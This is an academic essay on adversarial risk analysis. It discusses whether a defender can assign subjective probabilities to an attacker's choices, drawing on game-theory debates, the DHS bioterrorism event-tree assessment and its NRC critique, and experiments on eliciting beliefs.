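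$$0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000$$

The defender should therefore split the defence. The defender's own information about the two plans has not changed at all.

If the attacker can test both plans and prefers A when both would work, it chooses A with probability 0.3. It chooses B only if A would fail and B would succeed, which has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Otherwise it does not attack.

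| What the attacker can test | Probability of A | Probability of B | Lives saved by protecting B | Lives saved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Plan B only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Both plans | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

One sentence in the article gives the possible probabilities of A as 0.3, 0.4 or 1, but the article's list implies 0 instead of 1.

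The attacker's research matters only if it could change the attacker's choice. Suppose it could move B's chance of success only to 0.4 or 0.8, and A's only to 0.25 or 0.35. B would be the better plan whatever the attacker learned, so the defender should still protect B alone.

The success rate needs correcting along with the attack probabilities. Once the attacker can test B, it attacks B only when B will work, so an attack on B succeeds with probability 1 instead of 0.6. An analyst who multiplied the new attack probability by the old success rate would put the probability of a successful attack on B at 0.36, when it is actually 0.6.

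Brown and Cox conclude that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can test both plans, because that is the only case in which the attacker might not attack. But the research prevents only attacks that would have failed anyway. An attack succeeds with probability 0.72 if the attacker can test B alone or both plans, and with probability 0.6 if it can test neither. Under the best defence in each case, expected deaths are 144,000 with research and 60,000 without it.

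A change in the attacker's aim can change the recommendation, even if the attacker does no research and knows no more than the defender. Suppose that the attacker sees the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender protects B alone, the attacker expects 60,000 deaths from B and 300,000 from A, and switches to A. If the defender splits the defence, the attacker expects 120,000 deaths from B and 60,000 from A, and stays with B. Splitting is now much better than protecting B alone.

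### Does the example defeat subjective probability?

Brown and Cox were answering *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, by Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, first published in 2010. Ezell and colleagues had defended the use of event trees and similar methods for terrorism, as in the US government's bioterrorism assessment. They proposed estimating risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the size of the loss. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows, and that terrorism is no different from natural hazards in this respect.

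The two-target example shows that B's better chance of success is not enough to assess the attacker's choice, but a Bayesian defender can still treat the attacker's research as one more uncertainty. Suppose the defender assigns probability *q* to the attacker being able to test B, and 1 − *q* to the attacker being able to test neither plan. The probability of A is then 0.4*q* and the probability of B is 1 − 0.4*q*. Splitting the defence saves an expected 480,000 + 96,000*q* lives, which is more than 540,000 if *q* is above 0.625. A defender who puts *q* at 0.7 has a single action distribution, 0.28 for A and 0.72 for B, and should split the defence.

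Brown and Cox agree that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, for example with a decision tree, and urge them to do so. But they argue that a defender who does not know what research the attacker can do may not be able to find a uniquely correct probability. Such a defender, they say, should instead protect against a range of distributions, an approach called robust optimization.

Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, objected that the article repackaged limitations that Ezell and colleagues had already identified. They called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts assessing the probability of an attack consider what terrorists know. They also complained that toy examples did not prove the proposed methods would scale to real terrorism risk analysis.

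Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. They explained this using information partitions, which group together the situations a person cannot tell apart. The attacker's partition may be finer than the defender's. After testing B, the attacker can tell whether it works, but the defender cannot. The defender's information may therefore be insufficient to calculate the probability of each attack given the attacker's information.

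This is correct, but the defender does not need that probability. In the two-target example, the defender cannot know what the test will show but can still work out that the attacker will choose B with probability 0.6. The argument is stronger when the defender has not thought of the relevant possibility. Someone who had never considered that elite and ordinary teams might have different success rates would have no reason to model the difference. Bayesians and their critics disagree about whether a single distribution can adequately represent such ignorance.

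Brown and Cox defended the toy examples by saying that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is true, but a counterexample does not show how often the multiplication formula misleads real defenders, or by how much.

The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict. Brown and Cox had cited Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political judgement for the claim that expert probabilities about the actions of other nations and leaders tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell and Collins said it was unproven that this applied to intelligence analysts. They pointed to a US military research programme for predicting crises, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision (the share of predicted events that happen).

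Brown and Cox answered by citing Sean O'Brien's (2010) evaluation of that programme, in which simple models that mostly assumed recent conditions would continue came close to both standards. But those models missed every new outbreak and every end of a conflict, the changes a defender most needs warning of. The reply undermines the standards as evidence of useful forecasting, but Tetlock's evidence is about political events in general, not terrorist attacks.

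Other critics of the conventional methods kept using probabilities. In Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Gregory Parnell said that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. To correct this, Parnell proposed modeling the adversary's objectives. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) cites Brown and Cox on the limits of conventional risk analysis, then adopts adversarial risk analysis.

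## Can a reasoning opponent's choice be given a probability?

Brown and Cox doubted that a defender always knows enough to settle on one set of probabilities for an attacker's actions. Game theorists had already argued over the more basic question of whether a player should form probabilities for a rational opponent's choice at all, or deduce that choice from the structure of the game.

When John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded game theory in the 1940s, they took probability to mean long-run frequency (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017, *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*), which an opponent's single choice does not have. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested that a player could instead form a probability distribution over the opponent's strategies, using the strategic features of the game and psychological information about the opponent, and then choose the best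 action against that distribution (quoted in Aumann and Dreze, 2005, *Assessing Strategic Risk*).

### The exchange of 1982

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) used this suggestion to challenge game theory. They argued that a player in a game faces the same kind of problem as any other decision-maker. The player forms beliefs about what the others will do and then maximizes expected utility.

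The player may have opinions about what the opponent believes, but these matter only through their effect on the probabilities the player gives the opponent's actions. Suppose a bidder thinks a rival is confident with probability 0.7, and would bid high with probability 0.9 if confident and 0.2 if not. The bidder's probability of a high bid is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

On this view, Nash equilibrium and the other "solution concepts" of game theory have no special status. An equilibrium is a good prediction only if the player has reason to think the opponent will follow it. Kadane and Larkey suggested looking to cognitive psychology for theories of how people actually decide. They also thought that some standard distinctions, such as whether a game has two players or more, mattered less than game theorists supposed, and that whether the players meet once or repeatedly mattered more.

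Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) describe a 1983 article by DeGroot and Kadane about two Bayesians who follow this advice in a sequential game against each other. The players' best strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium, and neither player has to know the other's best choice.

John Harsanyi replied in the same issue of *Management Science*, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He argued that solution concepts describe what it means to act rationally when all the players expect each other to act rationally, so rejecting these concepts ignores the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He thought the real task was to find out how to choose the subjective probabilities "in a rational manner". He added that solution concepts can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

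After another brief reply from each side, Kadane and Larkey returned to the subject in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983). They argued that researchers often confuse how people should decide with how they do decide, and that poor testing of models allows the confusion to persist. This distinction weakens Harsanyi's first objection. Even if two rational players ought to play an equilibrium, a particular opponent may not, and a player needs evidence about that opponent to judge how likely they are to play it.

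Two notes in the same journal in 1983 moved the argument towards evidence and modelling. In *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Roth and Schoumaker discussed relevant empirical results. They had earlier found experimentally, in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (1982), that bargainers' subjective beliefs affected the outcome. If so, an analyst who knows only the payoffs cannot always predict the agreement. Michael Rothkopf, whose main concern was bidding, proposed a compromise in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, which described two models in which competitors respond partly to a rational analysis of their situation and partly to other factors.

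### Matching pennies

In a simple game, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the choices are the same and pays 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 0.5. A matcher who does this has an expected gain of 0, whatever the opponent does.

Suppose the matcher believes the opponent will play heads with probability 0.6. Playing heads then has an expected gain of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Kadane and Larkey consider this reason enough to play heads, because randomizing would make no use of whatever the matcher has noticed about the opponent.

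But if the opponent plays heads only 40% of the time, the matcher will lose an average of 0.2 per game, while randomizing would have broken even on average. Someone on Harsanyi's side could also ask where the 0.6 came from. An opponent who worked out the matcher's reasoning would play tails, and the matcher would lose 1 every time.

The matcher's probability should already account for the possibility of error, so that possibility alone is not a good objection. A matcher who thinks that the opponent's true rate of playing heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8 should also use 0.6. Playing heads would gain −0.2 on average at the first rate and 0.6 at the second, so its expected gain is still 0.2. The objection is a good one if the matcher's beliefs are less reliable than the matcher thinks, which only a record of past forecasts could show.

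The equilibrium mixture is also safe only in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the marshals example, the department's equilibrium strategy is to use marshals with probability 6/7. If the terrorists make an attempt, this gives the department an expected utility of about 65.7, while always using marshals gives 72. A cautious department that distrusted all its beliefs about the terrorists would therefore have no reason to randomize.

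Kadane and Larkey's approach also allows both players to expect to win. Suppose the opponent thinks that the matcher will play tails with probability 0.6, and therefore plays heads. Each player now expects to gain 0.2, although their gains must add up to zero, so at least one of them is too optimistic. Such disagreement is as ordinary as two people betting against each other on a horse race, but a theory of how rational players should form their beliefs would have to explain it.

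### How much does rationality rule out?

In separate articles in 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce worked out what players can conclude from common knowledge of the game and of one another's rationality. A player is rational if the chosen action maximizes expected utility for some belief about what the others will do. The analyst first deletes every action that is not a best reply to any belief. The analyst then deletes every remaining action that is not a best reply to any belief that gives zero probability to the deleted actions, and repeats this step until no more actions can be deleted. The actions that survive are called rationalizable.

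For example, suppose that an attacker can choose one of three sites and a defender can guard one of them. The attacker's utilities are:

| Site attacked | If unguarded | If guarded |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 0 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Attacking X is always better than attacking Z, so a rational attacker will never choose Z. A defender who knows this, and who wants only to guard the site under attack, will never guard Z. No further options can be ruled out this way. If the defender is likely to guard one of the two remaining sites, attacking the other is best. The defender could reasonably guard either, depending on which attack seems more likely.

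The defender should therefore give Z a probability of zero, but can give X any probability from 0 to 1. Even the conclusion about Z depends on knowing the attacker's utilities, since an attacker who cared about Z for some reason unknown to the defender might well attack it.

In matching pennies, rationality does not rule out either choice by the opponent. The opponent might play heads because they expect the matcher to play tails. They might expect tails because they think the matcher expects tails, and so on. A similar chain supports playing tails. The matcher can therefore believe that heads has probability 0.6, or 0.99, without contradicting the players' common knowledge of rationality. In this game, the information that Harsanyi accused Kadane and Larkey of throwing away would not have changed the matcher's probability.

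### Adding a common prior

Robert Aumann obtained a stronger result in 1987 by adding an assumption called a common prior. Players with a common prior disagree about probabilities only because they have different information. Aumann showed that if such players are all rational in every situation the model allows, their choices will follow a correlated equilibrium.

A correlated equilibrium can be described using an imaginary mediator, who draws a pair of actions from a distribution known to both players and privately tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can ever expect to gain by disobeying, given what their instruction suggests about the other player's action. Aumann's result does not require a mediator, because the players' private information can correlate their actions in the same way.

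In matching pennies, write $p_{HT}$ for the probability that the mediator tells the matcher to play heads and the opponent to play tails, and label the other three pairs in the same way. A matcher who receives "heads" will obey only if the opponent is at least as likely to have received "heads" as "tails", so $p_{HH} \ge p_{HT}$. The opponent wants the choices to differ, and will obey "tails" only if $p_{HT} \ge p_{TT}$. The other two instructions give two more conditions, and together they form a circle:

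$$p_{HH} \ge p_{HT} \ge p_{TT} \ge p_{TH} \ge p_{HH}$$

All four probabilities must therefore equal 1/4, so the matcher must believe that the opponent will play heads with probability 0.5. Common knowledge of rationality alone allowed any belief from 0 to 1, so only the common prior narrows it to a single number.

The same reasoning applies to the marshals example if the terrorists have the definite preferences assumed earlier. The department would have to set the probability of an attempt at 5/16, the department's break-even point, instead of 0.75, whatever its intelligence analysts said about these particular terrorists.

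In other games, even a common prior does not determine the probabilities. Larrouy and Lecouteux use the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose A or B. Each receives 3 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets nothing and the other gets 2. A is the better choice for a player who thinks the other will choose A with probability above 0.5.

A mediator could pick A with any probability *c* and B otherwise, then tell both players to choose the option picked. Neither player would want to disobey. An outsider who knows only that the players are rational and share a prior could therefore give any probability to a player's choosing A. To narrow it down, the outsider would need to know something else, such as what these players did last time.

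Aumann's assumptions are also controversial. Frahm argues in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* (2016) that Bayesian rationality does not inevitably lead to correlated equilibrium. Larrouy and Lecouteux object that theorists construct the players' prior beliefs from the choices those beliefs are supposed to explain. Once theorists have picked an equilibrium, they can find beliefs that make it rational, but this does not help a player who has not yet formed any beliefs. They cite Aumann and Adam Brandenburger's 1995 statement that such a system of beliefs "does not suggest actions to the players" and is a language for describing those actions.

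Larrouy and Lecouteux propose a psychological source of beliefs instead. People often predict others by imagining themselves in the same position and asking what they would do. This works well when the two people think alike, but it fails if, for example, one maximizes expected gain and the other always picks the action with the best worst case. In the Stag Hunt, the second player would choose B even if the first confidently expected A.

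### Betting on an opponent

Aumann and Dreze raise a different problem, how to define the probability at all. The usual definition relies on bets. Your probability of rain is 0.6 if you would be just as happy to receive a dollar if it rains as to receive a dollar with an objective chance of 0.6. Offering you this bet does not affect the weather, but a bet on an opponent's choice gives you a new interest in what the opponent does, and the opponent may take this into account.

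In their example, two players each choose left or right. Each gets 7 if both choose right, 1 if both choose left and nothing if they choose differently. It seems natural to expect both to choose right. If each player also has a side bet that pays 8 when the other chooses left, each gets 9 if both choose left and still gets 7 if both choose right. It is then no longer obvious that they will choose right.

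The bets in this example are larger than any prize in the original game. With side bets of less than 6, both players would still do better if both chose right. Aumann and Dreze object that keeping the bet secret does not avoid the problem, because an opponent who merely suspects a bet is playing a different game. Their objection matters for the definition, but a criminal is unlikely to change plans because two analysts might have made a small bet.

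Aumann and Dreze solve the problem without adding a new bet to the game. They compare lotteries over the game's outcomes only with options the player already has. In matching pennies, an analyst could ask the matcher to compare playing heads with a lottery in which the matcher wins 1 with probability *q* and otherwise loses 1. If the matcher is indifferent when *q* is 0.6, the matcher's probability that the opponent will play heads is 0.6.

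They prove that this approach works whenever a player's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility and the player always prefers an option that does better against every action of the opponent. Some utility function and probability distribution will then reproduce all those preferences. The distribution may not be unique. If two attacks would have the same results under every defence, the defender's preferences determine only their combined probability, but the defender does not need their separate probabilities to decide.

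Aumann and Dreze admit that they cannot fully explain the preferences in their construction in terms of observable choices, because making a player choose between just two strategies would also change the game. Marco Mariotti went further in 1995 and called for a "divorce" between game theory and individual decision theory. In *Decisions in games*, he doubts that the usual axioms can justify using subjective probability in games and argues that other foundations are at least as convincing.

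In *Elicitation for games*, Kadane, Levi and colleagues (2011) argue instead that analysts can elicit probabilities for an opponent's moves exactly as they would for any other uncertain event. They allow an event's probability to depend on the player's own action, which a defender needs when the attacker can see the defence.

Aumann and Dreze's theorem shows that a player can consistently assign probabilities to a reasoning opponent's choices, but not that those probabilities will be accurate. For example, a matcher who is indifferent at 0.6 has a well-defined belief even if the opponent always plays tails.

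### Prescribing for one side and describing the other

In *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), Raiffa developed the practical side of the 1957 suggestion and called the approach asymmetrically prescriptive and descriptive. The adviser tells one party how it should act and uses probabilities to describe how the others are likely to act. Game theorists usually prescribe for all parties, while psychologists usually describe them all. Raiffa's adviser holds the client to the standards of expected utility but does not assume that the opponent meets them.

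This approach answers Harsanyi's objection about discarded information. An adviser with good evidence that the opponent is rational and expects the client to be rational should use that evidence in the description. In the three-site example, that would mean giving Z a probability close to zero. Without such evidence, the adviser does not assume that the opponent is rational in this way.

An analyst taking Raiffa's approach can also use solution concepts as a guide to what people might do, as Harsanyi recommended. Suppose the department in the marshals example assigns a probability of 0.4 that the terrorists will follow the equilibrium, in which they make an attempt with probability 5/16. If they don't follow it, the department uses its analysts' estimate of 0.75. Its overall probability of an attempt is then 0.4 × 0.3125 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.575, so it should use marshals. It should use them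 unless it is certain that the terrorists will follow the equilibrium.

Harsanyi's demand for a rational way to choose the probabilities is harder to meet. The 0.4 and the 0.75 are both judgements, and telling an adviser to describe the opponent does not explain how to reach them. Adversarial risk analysis later supplied one method.

Raiffa's approach also doesn't settle how rational players would act if each expected the other to play rationally. A client often doesn't need the answer, because the client needs a good reply to one particular opponent. But if the opponent hires an equally good adviser, each adviser's description of the opposing side will have to include how that side's adviser describes the first adviser's client.

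## What happens when experts are asked for the distribution directly?

The most direct way to get probabilities for an opponent's actions is to ask someone who knows the opponent, such as an intelligence analyst, a police officer or a manager who used to work for the rival firm. This is quick, and experts can use evidence that no formal model includes. But they have to reason about the opponent's aims, information and likely reactions entirely in their heads.

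### Asking for the probabilities

Suppose a defender has two sites, X and Y, and is considering putting a guard at X. The analyst first lists what the attacker might do over a fixed period, such as the next year. The actions must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so the list includes "no attack". The expert then gives one distribution for each decision the defender might take:

| Attacker's action | Probability with no guard | Probability with a guard at X |
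|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Attack Y | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| No attack | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The guard lowers the probability of an attack on site X by 0.3. Since each column must add up to one, the expert has to reassign that 0.3, and here has moved 0.1 to site Y and 0.2 to "no attack". An expert asked only about site X would not have to say how much the guard deters the attacker and how much it diverts the attack elsewhere, as metal detectors seem to have diverted hijackers.

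The analyst also checks for coherence, which does not guarantee accuracy, by asking for the same probability in a different way. If the expert says that half of all attacks would be on X when there is no guard, the table implies a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for that attack, not 0.5. The analyst points out the conflict and lets the expert decide which answer to change.

If there are several experts, the analyst can average their distributions separately for each decision. If an expert's answers have to be multiplied together, the analyst should do that before averaging. Suppose one expert gives an attack a probability of 0.8 and thinks that 90% of attacks would be on X, while another gives 0.2 and 10%. Their probabilities for an attack on X are 0.72 and 0.02, which average 0.37. Averaging the two sets of answers first would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because it would ignore that the expert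 who expects an attack also expects it at X.

Disagreement between experts does not always affect the decision. In the routing example, suppose one expert puts the probability of an attack at 0.5 without the security key and 0.2 with it, while another says 0.7 and 0.4. The cheap route with the key has an expected utility of about −25 on the first expert's figures and −47 on the second's. Both are better than the safe route, at −89, and better than going without the key, so the user can buy the key without deciding which expert is right.

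### The bioterrorism risk assessment of 2006

The US Department of Homeland Security used expert probabilities on a much larger scale in its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment. A presidential directive required such an assessment every two years to guide spending on defence. The department's analysts ranked 28 biological threats using an event tree, a method from studies of nuclear power plant accidents. In an event tree for fires, every branch is a chance event, such as a sprinkler failing. Many branches in the department's tree were decisions by terrorists, such as the choice of target, and the analysts gave each option a probability.

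According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the tree had 17 stages. In theory, the tree for a single threat could contain up to 350 million paths, built from about 5,400 distinct probabilities. Many of these probabilities depended on the outcomes of earlier stages, so an expert had to consider the same choice under many circumstances.

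Slides in the Department of Homeland Security's *Attachments to the DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) describe how the analysts planned to ask experts for probabilities. An expert would give the probability that terrorists would choose the first option, then the probability that they would choose the second if they did not choose the first, and so on, with a range for each answer. The analysts treated the ends of each range as the 5th and 95th percentiles and fitted a beta distribution to them.

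The experts found these conditional questions difficult, so they gave probabilities for all the options at once, and the analysts converted them into conditional probabilities. For example, if an expert gives four options probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of the second option given that the terrorists reject the first is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The probability of the third given that they reject the first two is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

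For the 2008 assessment, the department developed a tool that let experts begin with comparisons. An expert might say that one option is the most likely and that the others are 25%, 50% and 75% less likely. The four options then have weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and dividing each weight by the total gives the same four probabilities as before.

At the department's request, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the 2006 assessment. The committee said in its 2008 report that the experts did not need to give a distribution for each probability, because using only the averages would give the same results. This is exact only if the uncertainties at different stages are independent. If two stages have the same probability of being passed, and it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the chance of passing both stages is (0.01 + 0.09)/2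 = 0.05, while multiplying the two averages gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

### An input or an output?

The committee mainly objected that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It thought it inappropriate to rely only on subjective probabilities for the decisions of intelligent, resourceful terrorists. In its view, the assessment's probabilities reflected past events, while terrorists look ahead and adjust their tactics to exploit any weakness in the defences. The committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected this and other faults.

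Another chapter of the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* adds that the probabilities of the terrorists' decisions did not depend on how much harm an attack would do. The committee proposed replacing the chance events with decisions, so that the terrorist in the model always chooses the option with the greatest expected damage. In one of its proposed models, the defender invests in defences, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack that remains, and the defender then limits the harm with the resources it has already bought.

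The Department of Homeland Security disputed a draft of the NRC report in its *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). It said that its intelligence analysts had discussed the terrorists' objectives and decision-making, and had considered the possible consequences, before giving their probabilities. The department also said that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed at a meeting that an analyst could take an adversary's intelligence into account in this way.

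This reply is correct, since an expert's answer of 0.3 can reflect any amount of thought about the terrorists' aims. But other people cannot inspect that thought or correct one part of it, and the expert has to be asked again whenever the defender considers a new defence. Asking again is easy for a table with two columns, but much harder for a tree with thousands of probabilities.

The Department of Homeland Security also objected that the committee's models assumed too well-informed an opponent. After a decade of modelling the consequences of such attacks, the US government still could not always predict them accurately, so terrorists were unlikely to know which of their early choices would do the most harm. A model of their decisions should therefore use the damage they expect to cause rather than the damage they would actually cause. The department argued that this would require even more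 information about the terrorists than its own method did.

The committee answered part of this objection by arguing that if terrorists pursue a goal other than maximum damage, the defender will do better than the model predicts. That is true for any particular defence, but it does not make the defence a good choice. A defender who plans for the worst attack may spend its budget guarding against one that no terrorist would attempt and leave a likelier target unprotected.

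The department supported its case with a poll of seven risk experts by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. Five, including Ralph Keeney, agreed that event trees and related methods are useful for analysing terrorism. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using those methods alone but wanted to supplement rather than replace them. The experts were not necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment, so the poll is evidence about the general approach and not about how the department carried it out.

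Ezell and von Winterfeldt also wrote a technical note proposing a way to deal with adaptation, in which experts first give probabilities for the current defences and then reassess them whenever the defender considers a new one. They also suggested asking for rankings or ratios, because an expert who cannot say how likely an attack is may still be confident that it is more likely than another. Ezell and colleagues, including Steve Bennett, the manager of the department's assessment, argued for event trees again in a 2010 article and presented game theory and other models as additional tools. The committee had recommended exploring models of intelligent adversaries "in addition to using event trees", so by then both sides accepted that the department should use more than one method.

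### Small probabilities and changed rankings

In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five of the committee's members made another argument against the event tree (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They observed that experts give a small probability to each step of an attack, and that multiplying these probabilities produces a number so small that even a catastrophic threat seems negligible. They argued that such a method would have dismissed the risk of the September 11, 2001 attacks.

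Multiplication alone does not cause this problem. If an attack has a probability of 0.1 and could happen in 10,000 equally likely ways, each way has a probability of only 0.00001, but these still add up to 0.1. The department's analysts did add up the scenarios for each threat. The argument is stronger if the experts make the same mistake at every stage. If they give half the correct probability at each of five steps, the result will be 32 times too small. This could easily happen with a determined group, because once it has chosen a target, it will probably choose whatever else it needs for the attack.

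*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (2010), which the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, later wrote with Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley, compares a conventional analysis that assigns probabilities to the attacker's decisions with a model in which defender and attacker take turns to choose. According to Newswise, they concluded that assessing probabilities of attacker decisions "will not increase our security", but they still wanted probabilities for attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks.

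An invented example with two plans illustrates how the choice of method can reverse a ranking, the effect that Parnell warned about:

| Plan | Damage | Experts' probability | Expected damage | Expected damage if the attacker maximizes damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 500 |
| Y | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 140 | 500 |

Plan Y is the greater risk under the experts' probabilities, but plan X is the only risk if the attacker always does as much damage as possible. The total is also much lower with the experts' probabilities. It will be lower whenever the experts give any weight to a less damaging plan, because including a smaller number brings an average below its largest number.

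Whether 140 is an underestimate depends on the attacker. If this attacker wrongly believes that plan X would do only 80 units of damage, it will choose plan Y, and the expected damage will be 100. The model that assumes the attacker will choose the most damaging plan would then overestimate the damage by 400, and the experts would overestimate it by 40. That model also assigns probabilities to the attacker's decision, because it gives plan X a probability of 1. A modeller who is unsure what the attacker wants or believes would need to spread that probability over more than one plan.

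Bioterrorist attacks are too rare for either side to have tested its method against real ones. The department ran a simpler analysis alongside the event tree. It confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities, but agreement between two of the department's own methods is not evidence that either predicts terrorists' actions well.

### Stated beliefs in laboratory games

Experiments with simple games do allow this check, because the researcher knows the payoffs and sees both players' moves. Each player states probabilities for the other's next move, usually with a payment for accuracy, and chooses their own move. The researcher can then test how accurate the probabilities were and whether the players acted on them.

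Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had students play a two-action game for 60 rounds and state their beliefs about what their opponent would do. As in matching pennies, the only equilibrium was for both players to randomize. The stated beliefs were very different from the record of the opponent's past moves and varied much more from round to round. Economists had usually assumed that players in such games form their beliefs from that record. Players chose the best reply to their own stated beliefs about 75% of the time, and these beliefs explained their moves better than the record did.

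Other researchers have used games that people play only once, which are closer to a decision about an unfamiliar opponent. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker (2008) gave participants 14 different games with three actions for each player. On average, participants failed to choose the best reply to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. They seemed to think harder about the opponent's incentives when predicting the opponent's move than when choosing their own.

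In *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Normal Form Games*, Pedro Rey-Biel (2009) found more consistency between stated beliefs and choices in ten games, each played once. But in *Investigating the Failure to Best Respond in Experimental Games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2022) again found that only just over half of choices were best replies, even though participants first stated how much they valued each outcome and what they expected the other player to do.

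| Study | Actions per player | Share of best replies to stated beliefs | Share expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | about 75% | 50% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | just over half | 33% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% |
| Alempaki and colleagues | 3 | just over half | 33% |

Charles Manski and Claudia Neri (2013) used a hide-and-seek game, in which one player tries to choose the same place as the other, and the other tries to choose a different one. They asked players how likely the opponent was to make each move, and what they thought the opponent believed about their own move. A large majority of choices were best replies to the players' beliefs about the opponent's move. Players differed in whether their two sets of beliefs were consistent with each other, which is discouraging for any method that relies on asking people about several layers of expectations.

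In *Information and Beliefs in a Repeated Normal-Form Game*, David Danz, Dietmar Fehr and Dorothea Kübler (2012) found that players formed more accurate beliefs and chose best replies more often over time when they saw the results of earlier rounds and knew the opponent's payoffs. If either kind of information was missing, the share of best replies stopped improving. An expert on terrorism usually has little feedback and does not know the terrorists' payoffs, so experiments that provide both may overstate how well direct elicitation would work in practice.

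Experts also differ from players in that they watch the conflict from outside. Thomas Palfrey and Stephanie Wang (2009), in *On Eliciting Beliefs in Strategic Games*, showed observers the early rounds of games from an earlier experiment and paid them for forecasts of the later ones. The observers' forecasts differed from the original players' in accuracy and calibration, so results about players may not apply to experts.

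### When beliefs and actions disagree

Some mismatches between beliefs and actions are unimportant. A matcher in matching pennies who gives heads a probability of 0.51 but plays tails gives up an expected gain of only 0.04. Other mismatches may reflect goals that the payoffs leave out, such as concern for the other player. Alempaki and colleagues allowed for such concerns, but doing so increased the share of best replies only slightly. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker allowed for random errors and still rejected the idea that the answers and the actions came from the same beliefs.

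People may form a belief about an opponent only when somebody asks for it, and not have it in mind when they act. An adviser can still use that belief if it is accurate, because the adviser, not the expert, calculates the best decision from it. If having to state probabilities makes people think more carefully about an opponent, those probabilities may be a better basis for a decision than the expert's own instinct about what to do. But in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment, stating beliefs had little effect on how people later played, so somebody still has to do the calculation.

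The mismatch is a more serious problem for predicting what the opponent will do. Suppose a captured document shows that an attacker expects site X to be unguarded and so believes it would do best there. If attackers are as inconsistent as the people in these experiments, a defender who predicts an attack on site X could easily be wrong, even if the document is genuine and the defender knows exactly what the attacker wants.

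### How incentives distort the answers

The Brier score rewards honesty from an expert who cares only about the average payment. A risk-averse expert may move an answer towards 0.5 to make the payment more predictable. An expert who also plays the game can use the forecast as insurance. For example, a matcher who plays heads will lose if the opponent plays tails, and can offset some of that loss by overstating the probability of tails. *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) found that this is not a major problem unless the opportunity is obvious, in which case many people take it. Paying at random for either the game or the forecast, but never both, removes the opportunity.

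The binarized scoring rule is a way to deal with risk aversion. It pays a fixed prize, and the expert's report affects only the chance of winning it. An expert who reports probability *r* wins with probability $1-(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $1-r^2$ if it does not. Honest reporting gives the best overall chance, however the expert feels about risk. For an expert who believes that an attack has a probability of 0.2, the chances are:

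| Reported probability | Chance of the prize if there is an attack | Chance if there is no attack | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson (2022) tested the rule in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They used events with known probabilities, so they could tell when a report was false. Participants given information about the incentives made more false reports than those who were not, and the errors tended towards the middle of the scale. When participants only had to choose among the pairs of chances the rule offers, most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance.

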